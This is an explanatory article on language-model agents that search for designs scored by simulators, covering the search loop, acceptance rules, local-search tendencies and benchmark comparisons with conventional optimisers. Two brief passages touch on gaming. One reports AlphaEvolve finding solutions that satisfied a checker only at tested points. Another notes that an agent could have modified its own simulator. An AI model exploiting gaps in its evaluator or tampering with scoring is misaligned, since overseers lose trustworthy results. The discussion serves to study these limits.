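# Language-model agents that search for designs scored by simulation, and how far their discovery claims can be trusted

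## What does the language model do, and what does the simulator do?

Engineers often find a good design by trial and error. They choose some dimensions or settings, simulate how the design would behave, and then change it. Search algorithms have long been able to make these choices. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models for this. These are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text or code in reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and work through many steps.

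The agent proposes a candidate, which is one complete design, set of parameters or program. An evaluator, which may be a simulator, a numerical checker or a laboratory experiment, then scores the candidate without the language model's help. The agent uses the score to propose the next candidate.

The separation matters because a language model can also invent a believable stress or cost. *NeutronGym* (2026), a set of tasks in designing neutron instruments, takes its score from a ray trace, a calculation of the paths that particles follow through the instrument, so the language model cannot hallucinate the score. *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (2026) divides the work in the same way to design a chip component that splits light between two channels. A small language model proposes the gap between the channels and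 judges whether the search has converged, while conventional solvers do all the physics calculations.

### One turn of the loop

*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) uses an agent in a loop to design the energy system of an office building in southern Italy. The agent chooses which equipment to install, such as solar panels, a battery or a heat pump, and how large to make it.

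The search space is the set of all permitted designs, here seven on/off switches and eighteen sizes and efficiencies. The objective is the number that the search tries to lower, the cost of buying and running the system over 25 years in today's money. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable design must meet. In this case the equipment must cover the building's whole demand for electricity, heat and cooling, with a feasibility tolerance of 0.001 kilowatt-hours over the year. The evaluation budget is 50 simulations. A run goes like this:

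1. The researchers write the problem statement: the procedure, the rules, the energy prices and the data for each technology.
2. The agent reads the record of earlier attempts, writes down what it will change and why, and edits one to three related values in a configuration file.
3. A script checks the file. Every value must lie in its range, and the design must include at least one source of heat. The script blocks an invalid file before the simulation starts, and the attempt costs nothing.
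4. The simulator works out the cheapest way to run the equipment through all 8,784 hours of the year 2024. This takes about seven seconds.
5. The agent receives the cost, its breakdown by item and any demand that the system failed to meet.
6. A second script compares the result with the best valid design so far. It keeps the new file or restores the old one, and logs a verdict: kept, worse, infeasible, out of range or crashed.
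7. The agent reads the verdict and proposes again, until it has spent the budget.

Every run started from a single heat pump that was too small for the building. The simulator adds 1,000 euros to a design's cost for each kilowatt-hour of unmet demand, so that infeasible designs score very badly. The starting design came out at about 977 million euros.

Studies differ in what they count against the evaluation budget. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares agents with older methods, counts only evaluations of the objective, and leaves out validity checks, tool calls and the model's own computing. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent fifteen simulations of about two hours each to improve a stent, the small tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. Checking a design did not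 count towards the fifteen, but a design that passed the check and then failed to simulate did. In the office-building study, the validity check saved only some of the methods from simulating invalid designs, while random search and a Bayesian optimiser used a full simulation on every design without a heat source. To compare how many evaluations two methods needed, readers therefore have to know what was counted for each.

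Systems also differ in how strictly they separate the evaluator from the agent. Buonanno and colleagues told their agent not to read or modify the simulator, but nothing prevented it from doing so, and they checked the session transcripts afterwards. AlphaEvolve, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, cannot modify its evaluation function, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system.

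### Four rounds with a wooden beam

Suppose a wooden beam two metres long rests on a support at each end and carries 2,000 newtons at its middle, roughly the weight of two large men. The objective is to make the beam as light as possible without letting it sag more than 10 millimetres. The search space is the beam's width and height in centimetres. The validity check rejects any beam more than five times as tall as it is wide, because a very thin beam would tip over.

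The evaluator is a pair of formulas. The sag in millimetres is 40,000 / (width × height³), and the mass in kilograms is width × height / 10. The agent receives the results but not the formulas, and is allowed four evaluations.

| Round | Width × height (cm) | Mass (kg) | Sag (mm) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 × 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 | Starting design |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10 | 4.5 | 8.9 | Kept |
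| 2 | 3 × 12 | 3.6 | 7.7 | Kept |
| 3, first attempt | 2 × 13 | – | – | Blocked by the validity check, free |
| 3, second attempt | 2.5 × 12 | 3.0 | 9.3 | Kept |
| 4 | 2.4 × 11.5 | 2.8 | 11.0 | Rejected, sags too far |

In round 1 the agent trims the beam only slightly. The change in round 2 relies on the fact that a beam's stiffness grows with the cube of its height but only in proportion to its width, which no score has yet shown. An agent that knows this from its training can trade width for height to get a beam that is both lighter and stiffer. Such prior knowledge is held in the model's fixed weights before any score arrives. In round 4 the agent finds the lightest beam, but that beam breaks the constraint, so the 3.0-kilogram beam remains the best valid design.

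A little algebra gives a better beam than the one the search found. It measures about 2.4 × 11.9 centimetres, weighs 2.83 kilograms and meets every rule. A reader couldn't tell from the table that a better beam exists. A search returns the best candidate it has found, but that alone doesn't show how close the candidate is to the best possible design.

### Keeping or rejecting a candidate

The beam example used hill climbing, the simplest acceptance rule. The rule keeps a candidate that is valid and strictly better than the best so far, and otherwise goes back to the previous best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a network of 50 points that should have as many links as possible but no closed loop of three or four links. The search starts from a random network, adds or removes a link, and keeps the change if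 the score improves. It stops when no single change helps, which may leave it at a local optimum that is still far from the best network.

Simulated annealing lets the search walk downhill now and then. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse candidate with probability

exp(change in score / temperature),

where the change is negative, because the candidate is worse, and the temperature is a positive number that shrinks as the search goes on. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, used the rule with a language-model agent that wrote rules for diagnosing breast cancer. A candidate that misclassified one more of the 114 validation cases lost 0.0088 of accuracy. At Li's starting temperature of 0.054, the search would accept that loss with probability 0.85. Li multiplied the temperature by 0.7 after every round, so the same loss would get through about half the time in round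 5 and about one time in fifty in round 10. By then the method is hill climbing in all but name.

Neither rule depends on where the candidate came from. Buonanno and colleagues used this in one of their baselines, which had the same acceptance rule as the agent but changed one to three settings at random. Any gap between the baseline's results and the agent's therefore comes from how the changes were chosen.

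### Two ways to use a score

A search that makes random changes and accepts or rejects them by a rule uses the scores for little more than choosing which design to start from next. Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES, two conventional optimisers often compared with agents, extract much more information from the scores.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. The model gives every untested candidate a predicted score and an uncertainty, and an acquisition function combines the two into a single measure of how useful a test would be. When higher scores are better, one common version adds the prediction to a multiple of the uncertainty. If the multiple is 2, a candidate with a predicted score of 10 and an uncertainty of 1 gets 12, while one with a predicted score of 8 and an uncertainty of 3 gets 14, so the optimiser tests the second.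 The tutorial *Thinking inside the box* (2022) explains that this balances exploring the unknown against exploiting what already looks good. The acquisition function takes much less compute than a simulation, so the optimiser can search it thoroughly before choosing each candidate to test.

CMA-ES draws each batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution centred on its current estimate of the best point. It then shifts the centre towards the better candidates and adjusts its step size. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have improved the score, as *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes. In the beam example, the distribution would gradually stretch towards narrower, taller beams. CMA-ES would have to learn from scores that this direction is better, whereas the agent already had that information in round 2.

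*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses one notation for both kinds of method, in which x is a candidate, y is its result, k is the step number, and q is the procedure that produces the next candidate.

| | Conventional optimiser | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Next candidate | xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ) | xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ) |
| After the result | θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁) | cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁) |
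| What θ is | The optimiser's internal state | The model's weights |
| What θ holds at the start | Nothing about this task | Everything from training |

For the conventional optimiser, θ carries a step number because the update rule U changes it after every score. In Bayesian optimisation, θ describes the fitted statistical model, and in CMA-ES it is the centre, step size and shape of the distribution. For the language model, θ has no step number because it is the model's weights, which stay fixed for the whole run. Only the context c, the text that the model reads before it answers, changes: next candidate = q(fixed weights, context).

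The symbol π stands for the software around the model, which selects what goes into that context. In the office-building study, the software supplied every design the search had kept, the ten most recent failures, and a note of at most ten lines that the agent rewrote every four experiments.

A new score can therefore change the model's input, but not how the model processes it. The agent can make a sensible first guess, whereas a conventional optimiser starts with no knowledge of the problem. However, no built-in rule forces the agent to explore, and Redko and colleagues found that models given only coordinates and scores tend to stay close to the best point so far.

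The contrast is less clear in practice, for two reasons. First, an agent that can write code can fit a statistical model of its own. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that, while arranging the blocks of a chip, fitted a simple linear model to the layouts it had already tested and used the pattern to build the next layout. In the notation above, that fitted model is part of the context, so the agent as a whole adapted even though the language model's weights did not change.

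The other complication is that the methods use different amounts of the simulator's output, y. Standard Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES use only the score from each simulation. Starostina and colleagues' agent also received the strain at each of the stent's 60 bends and could analyse the full results with its own code. An agent may therefore need fewer simulations simply because it gets more information from each one.

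### What the agent writes

Agents also differ in what they pass to the simulator. In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes the parameters directly, as in the office-building study. *zenDot* (2026), a platform for designing quantum devices, gives the agent only one variable per study, along with its bounds and a number of simulations. Every proposal triggers a new physics calculation.

An agent can instead write a program that produces the design. This helps when a good design has a short description. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a few lines of code can build many elegant mathematical objects but often can't build the countless mediocre ones, so a search through short programs tends to avoid them. More often, they used AlphaEvolve to write programs that themselves search for good objects. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds.

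One slow call to the language model can therefore start millions of fast trials. This also makes the evaluation budget hard to define, because each scored candidate is a program that has already scored millions of others internally.

The agent can also direct a conventional optimiser, which chooses the numerical values. The survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes one example, Opt-MetaOpenFOAM, a system for fluid-flow problems. Its language models identify the adjustable parameters and their ranges and coordinate the simulations, while external software does the optimising. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) call this tool-augmented optimisation and argue that it is easier to audit than direct optimisation.

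Real systems mix these arrangements. The stent agent formally wrote parameters, as many as 1,200 in one design, but it used short Python programs to generate the files. Systems also differ in who runs the search. In most program-writing systems, people fix the search procedure in advance and the model only makes proposals, whereas *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets the agent decide which earlier attempts to build on.

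### Origins, 2023 to 2025

This work developed over about two years, with models that are now obsolete. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) put past solutions and their scores into a prompt and asked for better ones. In one test, the model had to find the two numbers that define a straight line through noisy data. The prompt left out the scoring formula because a model given the formula could often calculate the answer directly. GPT-4 needed an average of 17 distinct guesses when the answer was close to the starting points and 116 when it was far away. On route-planning problems, it found the shortest route in all five cases with 10 stops and in none with 50.

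FunSearch, from the same year, evolved short functions instead of solutions. In *LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposed the form of a physical law and a simulator tuned its constants. On one task, the error was 0.00005 with tuning and 90 without it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) extended the FunSearch approach from single functions to whole files of code.

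### What a good score proves

An exact checker gives the strongest evidence. If a program counts the links in a network and confirms that it has no forbidden loops, then a valid network with that many links exists, regardless of who proposed it or how. But the proof covers only what the program checks. In some of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, a condition had to hold everywhere but the checker tested it only at separate points, and AlphaEvolve found solutions that passed at those points and broke the condition between them. Finding a valid network also doesn't prove that none with more links exists.

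A physical simulation can show only that a design does well in the model, which always leaves something out. Starostina and colleagues searched for stent designs with a reduced model that simulates the stent's expansion in about two hours. This model omits damage to the metal and the earlier step of squeezing the stent onto its balloon. A high-fidelity model that includes both takes 17 to 39 hours per run, too long for the search, so they used it only to check a design afterwards.

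Omissions from the scoring model can affect which design wins. In the office-building study, the best design had every efficiency at its upper limit because the cost model included no extra cost for efficient equipment. The score was correct under that model, but real suppliers charge more for such equipment.

Simulation scores also contain a kind of noise. When Starostina and colleagues rebuilt nearly identical stents, the scores shifted by up to 0.003 (the original design scored 0.16), so the researchers ignored differences of 0.004 or less. Some evaluators replace simulation of the mechanism with a learned surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the result from earlier data. Chen and colleagues used one to score candidates for database tuning. A high score from a surrogate is a prediction of good performance, and that prediction may be poor for settings unlike those in its data.

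A laboratory measurement needs no model of the physics, because it is made on the real object. But it is slow, and AlphaEvolve excludes tasks that need manual experiments because they can't be scored automatically. A measurement also covers only one sample, in one apparatus, on one day. A second sample made from the same recipe may score differently, so it takes measurements of several samples to learn much about the recipe.

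## Why do these agents behave as local search?

A score measures one candidate and doesn't show where to look next, so the agent has to decide. It usually proposes a small change to one of the best candidates so far, which is local search. A hill-climbing acceptance rule encourages this by returning to the best design after every failure. Agents seldom propose something completely different, even though the rule allows it.

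### The first proposal brings most of the gain

Li had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 write diagnosis rules for breast cancer and, in three other tasks, choose settings for machine-learning programs. The agent could read training logs and error reports as well as scores. In all four tasks, most of the improvement came in the first round.

In one job, the agent tuned the training of a small language model that classifies text as positive or negative. The logs showed that the model was learning too slowly, so the agent raised the learning rate and adjusted some related settings. Accuracy on the validation data rose by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the run. The second round added only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and then the search stalled. The agent that redesigned a stent also began with one large step.

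A good first guess has to come largely from prior knowledge. In the image-classification job, the agent set 16 values, and two of its three runs ended with the same 16. Li couldn't tell whether the agent had worked them out or remembered good settings from its training data.

Li also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, on two of the jobs, but it didn't help. On the cancer rules, hill climbing averaged 95.9% accuracy on the test data and annealing 94.1%, a difference of about two patients out of 114. On a job that predicted people's income from census data, the averages were 0.9314 and 0.9313, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is a tie, since Li treats differences below about 0.005 as noise with three runs per method. Annealing needed about 28 evaluations to reach its income score, and hill climbing needed about 13.

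The scores can be pictured as a landscape in which similar candidates lie close together and good ones lie in valleys. Annealing is useful when a search has several valleys to move between. Li's explanation for why the rule mattered so little is that the agent proposes candidates from only one valley, so accepting a worse one just leads to another spot in the same valley. The income job fits this explanation. Li told three agents to search in different ways, and they all arrived at similar settings. CMA-ES found an unusual combination that none of the agents tried, but it scored 0.9317, the same as the best agent run, so the agents lost almost nothing by missing it on this job.

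### Many small improvements

Li's searches lasted only a few rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied longer ones in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026). They ran each of 15 models twice on each of eight tasks. Each run lasted 30 generations of up to ten candidates, and they analysed about 72,000 candidates in total. The tasks were to find short routes through 30 or 60 cities, write better prompts, fit equations to data and write rules for packing items into bins. On each task, every model started from the same candidates and used the same selection rule, so any difference in the results came from the candidates the models proposed.

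The researchers called a generation a breakthrough if it improved on the best score so far. A search's breakthrough rate is the share of its generations that are breakthroughs. If 9 of 30 generations set a new best, the rate is 0.3.

The researchers measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. For routes, the distance is the share of city-to-city links that two routes don't have in common. A route through 30 cities that shares 24 of its 30 links with the most similar earlier route has a novelty of 0.2, before they rescale the values for each task.

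| Measure | Share of the variation in final scores that it explains |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough rate | 20% |
| Model's score without any search | 10% |
| Average novelty | 0.1% |

The first result is partly expected. All the searches on a task start from the same best score, so a search that improves more often will tend to finish higher. A second analysis is more informative because it looks at single steps. Models that made larger changes to their parent candidates generally finished with worse scores, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how often a new candidate beat its parents. Large changes seem to lower final scores because they improve on the parents less often.

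This also helps explain why novelty didn't predict success. A route can be novel because it improves one stretch of a good route or because it scrambles the whole thing, and the scrambled route gets a higher novelty score. Zhang and colleagues found that novelty made a breakthrough more likely only when the candidates in a generation were close together. On the 60-city task, Mistral-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well without search. During search, Mistral-7B kept producing novel routes without improving much, while Gemini gradually narrowed its search and kept finding shorter routes.

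A model's ability to refine is also partly separate from its general ability. Without search, GPT-4o averaged 53 out of 100 across the tasks and the much smaller Mistral-24B averaged 43. After 30 generations, GPT-4o reached 77 and Mistral-24B reached 82.

To test whether skill at refining causes better results, the researchers had a model that was worse at refining produce some of the candidates. The more it produced, the worse the results became on the 60-city and packing tasks, though the effect on prompts was less consistent. This supports a causal link, but the two models may also have differed in other ways.

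Most of the 15 models date from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are long obsolete. The selection rule also favoured local search, because only the top fifth of candidates could become parents. A promising but unfinished idea with a middling score could not be developed further. The results show which models do well under this greedy rule, but a different rule might have favoured other models.

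### How much of the space does the agent search?

Redko and colleagues gave three newer models problems that they couldn't recognise from a description. Each model received only the permitted range of each variable and a list of its earlier guesses with their scores. It had 50 guesses to find the lowest value, as did CMA-ES.

Coverage measures how widely each method searched. It is the area of a circle around the method's guesses, divided by the area of the whole search space. The circle is centred on the average position of the guesses and just reaches the farthest one. With five variables, it becomes a five-dimensional ball. Low coverage shows that the search stayed in a small region, but high coverage doesn't prove that it was thorough, because one distant guess is enough to make the circle large.

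They also measured how straight the path from guess to guess was:

straightness = distance from first guess to last / total distance travelled.

The straightness of a path is the distance from its start to its end, divided by its length. Someone who walks 3 kilometres east and then 4 kilometres north ends up 5 kilometres from the start after walking 7, so the straightness is 0.71. A straight path has a value of 1, and a path of 50 steps in random directions has a value of about 0.14.

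The table gives averages for the three models, with CMA-ES second in each pair.

| Problems | Wins | Coverage | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random formulas, 2 variables | 82–18 | 35% / 45% | 0.62 / 0.16 |
| 100 physical systems, 2 variables | 40–60 | 22% / 71% | 0.68 / 0.17 |
| 48 standard test problems, 2 variables | 26–22 | 26% / 37% | 0.66 / 0.18 |
| 48 standard test problems, 5 variables | 13–35 | 20% / 41% | 0.53 / 0.11 |

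The models moved in one main direction and usually stayed within a smaller region, whereas CMA-ES changed direction more and searched more widely. More guesses didn't help the models do better against CMA-ES. On the five-variable problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES in 12 of 48 comparisons when each had 50 guesses, and in only 5 of 48 when each had 100.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one large exception to the averages. On the random formulas, it covered 71% of the space, more than CMA-ES did, and won 89 of the 100 problems. On the physical systems, it covered only 14% and won 40. So a model that searches widely on one kind of problem may not do so on another. Chen and colleagues saw similarly uneven results in a test of seven models that included GPT-6 Astra.

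A further test removed the effect of the model's own early guesses. Redko and colleagues scored ten random points, showed them to a model and asked it for five more. They used three models and two prompts, one of which told the model to work like Bayesian optimisation, a method designed to test uncertain regions as well as good ones. In all six combinations, including those with the Bayesian prompt, the next proposal lay nearest to the best of the ten points. The models' written reasoning described small steps around that point, often as a rough form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill.

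### Common code and unusual sizes

The same researchers then had the models write fast kernels, a practical problem where the models did have relevant knowledge. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip. The models had to write in CUDA, which is widely used, or in TVM IR, a much rarer language. They received errors or timings after each attempt and had up to five attempts in all.

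The share of kernels that worked generally rose over the five attempts in CUDA, but it fell in TVM IR. On the harder kernels with small inputs, for example, gpt-oss-120b went from 33% to 44% correct in CUDA and from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. The TVM IR figures started higher because the model received a working program to speed up. It then broke many of these programs while trying to improve them.

On the benchmark's usual input sizes, the models writing TVM IR did about as well as MetaSchedule, a conventional program that learns from timings which versions to try next. But when the researchers shrank the inputs to less common sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases.

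Another experiment may explain what went wrong. When researchers asked the models for CUDA kernels at ten input sizes, the models kept choosing the same few settings. For one operation on a large input, the kernel took 0.167 milliseconds with 256 threads, the models' most common choice, and 0.095 with 1,024. Repeating the input size at the end of the prompt, with an instruction to optimise for it, had no measurable effect.

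These results suggest that feedback works best when the model already knows the language and the typical solutions well. They don't prove it, because the CUDA and TVM IR tasks also differed in other ways, including the starting program.

The three studies fit a single explanation, in which the agent starts with a guess based on what similar problems usually need and then improves it in small steps. The search is quick and uses little of the budget if the guess is in a good region, but the agent may use the rest of its budget in a poor region if it starts there.

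### Do fixed weights explain it?

Redko and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the model's fixed weights, because new scores don't change how the model interprets them.

If fixed weights alone caused the local search, changing what the model reads shouldn't help much. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) varied what the model reads in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*. Claude Opus 5 had 120 evaluations to find the best point of well-known test functions. In one version it saw only the earlier points and scores, much like the models in Redko and colleagues' study. In the other it could also read its own earlier reasoning.

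The researchers disguised some of the functions by swapping, flipping and stretching the axes and rescaling the scores. The table shows the gap between the score of the best point found and the true optimum on two disguised functions with five variables, so smaller gaps are better.

| Method | Ackley function | Rastrigin function |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, points and scores only | 16.0 | 23.9 |
| Opus 5, with its earlier reasoning | 0.35 | 8.4 |
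| Bayesian optimisation | 3.5 | 20.3 |
| Random search | 18.6 | 39.4 |

One version did little better than random search on the Ackley function and the other beat Bayesian optimisation, although both had the same weights. A model with fixed weights can therefore still search well. Notes about earlier attempts can partly replace an optimiser's internal state. Redko and colleagues' models had no such notes, which may be part of the reason they did worse.

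However, Opus 5 sometimes recognised a function and recalled where its optimum was. It found the exact optimum on the original versions of these two functions and did worse on the disguised versions, though it still recognised some of them. Hu and colleagues tracked the best score after each evaluation but not how widely the guesses were spread, so Opus 5 may still have searched locally, only from a better starting point.

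Richer feedback had a similar effect in Li's results. One income group was three times as common as the other, and in all three runs, a simple version of the income agent that was given only past settings and scores did not account for this. The full agent, which could examine the results in detail, consistently identified the imbalance and corrected for it.

There is better evidence that prior knowledge discourages exploration. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), models chose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, and they explored less when the options had meaningful names. Exploring less helped when the names pointed to the better rewards but seriously hurt performance when they didn't. Prior knowledge of the task can't be the whole explanation, though, because models still stayed near the best point on Redko and colleagues' hidden functions, which had no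 meaningful names.

### Does training favour likely answers?

Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Redko and colleagues speculate, without testing the idea, that this training leads a model to propose the most likely candidate when the search needs an unusual one.

The local behavior may come partly from the model itself, not only from the scores. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran chains in which a model changed a short program 300 times in a row. They accepted every valid change without scoring it, so there was no reward for staying close to a good program. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation was in small details, such as replacing "left" with "right". Random changes made with a conventional method didn't produce comparable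 repetition.

A model can therefore keep returning to familiar forms even when no acceptance rule pushes it to. That fits the idea that models favour likely answers, but it doesn't show which part of their training is responsible. Later training, in which models learn to follow instructions and solve problems, could have the same effect. A proper test would compare models that differ only in their training.

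Early results can also strongly influence which option an agent chooses. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two partners was better at a job. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, even though in many of the 30 runs it was the worse partner. Perhaps the models treat a few early scores as much stronger evidence than they are, but the experiment doesn't establish why they commit so soon.

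### When greedy search is enough

Greedy search works when good solutions are easy to reach from many starting points, as they were with Redko and colleagues' random formulas. The score was the absolute value of a formula, so it reached a perfect zero wherever the formula changed sign. With two variables, these zeros typically form whole curves across the search space. An agent moving downhill from almost anywhere had a good chance of reaching one, which helps explain the models' 82 wins out of 100.

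The physical systems were harder. The model had to match a curve by finding two hidden constants, such as those that describe a pendulum's swing. Usually only one small region of possible values gives a close match. A local search in the wrong place can steadily reduce its error without ever getting near that region.

Suppose the only valley that leads to the best solution takes up 2% of the search space. Fifty random guesses would land in it at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An agent that makes one guess and then only refines it has a 2% chance, unless prior knowledge guides that guess. But spending the whole budget on 50 random guesses would leave nothing for refining the solution. A good optimiser has to both explore and refine. Hybrids such as Centaur, which lets a language model override CMA-ES's proposals, are meant to combine the strengths of the two methods.

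In real design problems, the valleys often correspond to different design ideas. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, using newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. One task was to design drug-like molecules. Chemists can make many molecules from one scaffold, a central framework, by attaching different groups of atoms to it. A search can therefore keep producing new molecules without trying a new scaffold.

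The researchers calculated the effective number of scaffolds among each run's 50 best molecules, a count that gives less weight to rare scaffolds. If 49 molecules share one scaffold and one molecule has another, the effective number is about 1.1. Across four models, the average effective number fell from around 40 early in the search to between 1.2 and 2.6 at the end. All 20 runs finished with scores below 4.3, while the best known molecule scores 4.7. Some narrowing is inevitable in a list of the best candidates, but the gap to the best known molecule shows that these runs had narrowed too far.

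Narrowing the search did little harm on a smaller problem. The task was to choose 4 members of a 62-member dolphin network whose average state would best track that of the whole group. There are only 557,845 possible choices, so the researchers could check them all. The models' average errors came within 5% of the lowest possible. On a larger network of 217 people in a student residence, however, the average errors were about three to six times those of a published solution.

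The kernel searches in the same study suggest one way agents miss better ideas. After writing the first version of a new approach, the agent went on to write dozens more if it beat the current best kernel, but usually only a few if it was slower. The approach that human experts used almost always started out slower, so the agent often abandoned it before it could catch up. Ran and colleagues observed this pattern but didn't test whether having the agent try more versions before moving on would have fixed it.

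Attempts to make the molecule search more varied, including more random output, web searches and a second model, brought occasional large gains, but 74% of the 65 runs still showed signs of harmful narrowing. Telling the model about a better design idea worked well for some models. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from an average of 4.0 to 4.7, matching the best known molecule, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 4.0 to 4.5. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 received the same kind of hint partway through their searches and didn't improve on average.

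## When does an agent beat a conventional optimiser on the same budget?

An agent that makes a good first guess and then refines it should have its biggest advantage when simulations are scarce. A fair test gives the agent and the conventional optimiser the same starting candidates and the same evaluation budget. Chen and colleagues ran such a test with AgenticBBO-Bench, a set of 77 tasks in five families.

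One family of tasks consists of synthetic functions, mathematical formulas that the agent sees only as numbered variables and scores. The practical tasks are choosing settings for machine-learning programs, tuning databases, placing the large blocks of a chip to keep its wires short, and designing molecules. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and could write and run code between evaluations. In the direct-prompting comparison, the same model read the task and the earlier scores and simply named the next candidate.

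### The score and the results

Each run receives one number:

score = 0.7 × average quality during the run + 0.3 × quality at the end.

Quality measures the best candidate found so far, with 0 for the best starting candidate. On most tasks, a candidate scores 0.6 if it matches the result that ordinary Bayesian optimisation reaches by the end of the same budget, and better candidates score closer to 1. On the molecule tasks, the scale is linear from the best starting molecule to a known upper limit.

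Suppose one search reaches a quality of 0.6 at its first evaluation and never improves, so it scores 0.60. Another search climbs steadily from 0 to 0.8, so its average is 0.4 and its score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52. The first search scores higher despite its worse final design, so the formula favours agents, which tend to make their largest gains at the start. The formula suits someone who may have to stop early, but an engineer who will spend the whole budget and build one design would prefer the second search.

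| Family | Tasks | Evaluations (given + new) | Agent | Direct prompting | Best conventional optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 24 | 20 + 100 | 0.661 | 0.460 | 0.592 (TuRBO) |
| Machine-learning settings | 25 | 5 + 25 | 0.554 | 0.519 | 0.432 (Bayesian optimisation) |
| Database tuning | 6 | 50 + 200 | 0.525 | 0.388 | 0.660 (TuRBO) |
| Chip design | 12 | 50 + 200 | 0.544 | 0.465 | 0.527 (Bayesian optimisation) |
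| Molecular design | 10 | 50 + 200 | 0.840 | 0.565 | 0.127 (Bayesian optimisation for molecules) |

The agent came first in four families, but its lead in chip design was only 0.017, with two runs per task. A few lucky runs could produce a gap of that size.

In database tuning, the agent lost clearly to TuRBO and narrowly to ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which scored 0.531. TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches a box around the best point so far, enlarging the box after successes and shrinking it after failures. So staying near the best point need not be a weakness if the step size adapts. Knowledge of databases may also have helped less than expected, because the evaluator was a surrogate and, according to the task description, a setting that affects a real database might have no effect in the surrogate.

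The agent's huge lead in molecular design probably comes more from knowing the target than from skill at searching. One task asks for a molecule that resembles both camphor and menthol. The agent could read both structures and the formula for the score, although Chen and colleagues told it not to calculate the score itself. The conventional optimisers had only the scores of the molecules they tested.

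This also affects the overall ranking. In a smaller test, seven language models each attempted one task from every family. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.584, against 0.493 for Bayesian optimisation. Without the molecule task, Bayesian optimisation averaged 0.530, and only GPT-6 Astra beat it, with 0.579. Each model had one run per task, so the exact order is unreliable, but most of these agents had no general advantage over a standard optimiser.

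### Why code helps on unnamed functions

The agent scored 0.661 on the synthetic functions, well above CMA-ES at 0.484. The models tested by Redko and colleagues usually lost to CMA-ES on five-variable functions from the same standard collection, but they named points without running any code, which may explain the difference. With direct prompting, which works the same way, DeepSeek scored 0.460 on the synthetic functions, slightly below CMA-ES.

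The agent with code could instead fit its own model to the scores without using any of its evaluation budget, then submit only the most promising point, as it did when arranging the blocks of a chip. It also kept one session open throughout the run, so it could return to its earlier reasoning, which had helped Opus 5 in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the code from that of the session.

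Giving the agent ready-made optimisers lowered its average score. Across eight tasks, the average fell from 0.589 for the ordinary agent to 0.574 with a tool that suggested candidates by Bayesian optimisation, and to 0.538 with a full set of such tools. The effect varied widely by task. The Bayesian suggestions raised the score from 0.503 to 0.680 on one database and cut it from 0.460 to 0.315 on another. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent's own analysis can adapt to the pattern of a particular problem, whereas the supplied tool applies the same assumptions to all of them.

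### Handing over the search

If the agent helps mainly at the start of a search, a conventional optimiser might be able to finish the search. Chen and colleagues tested this on two synthetic functions and two machine-learning tasks. The agent made about a third of the new evaluations, and another method continued from that point.

| Search | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent throughout | 0.569 |
| Agent, then TuRBO | 0.570 |
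| Agent, then a simple local search | 0.533 |
| Agent, then Bayesian optimisation | 0.524 |
| TuRBO throughout | 0.475 |
| Bayesian optimisation throughout | 0.451 |

TuRBO did as well as the agent from that point on, without further calls to the language model. The agent's early choices therefore account for most of its lead over TuRBO on these tasks. The scoring formula makes the results look somewhat more alike than they are, because all the searches that began with the agent share the same early progress.

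Having the agent write a reusable optimiser in advance was less dependable. The six optimisers it developed on practice tasks averaged 0.501 on new tasks. One scored 0.607 on the practice tasks but 0.279 on the new ones.

### Rough layouts and fine adjustments

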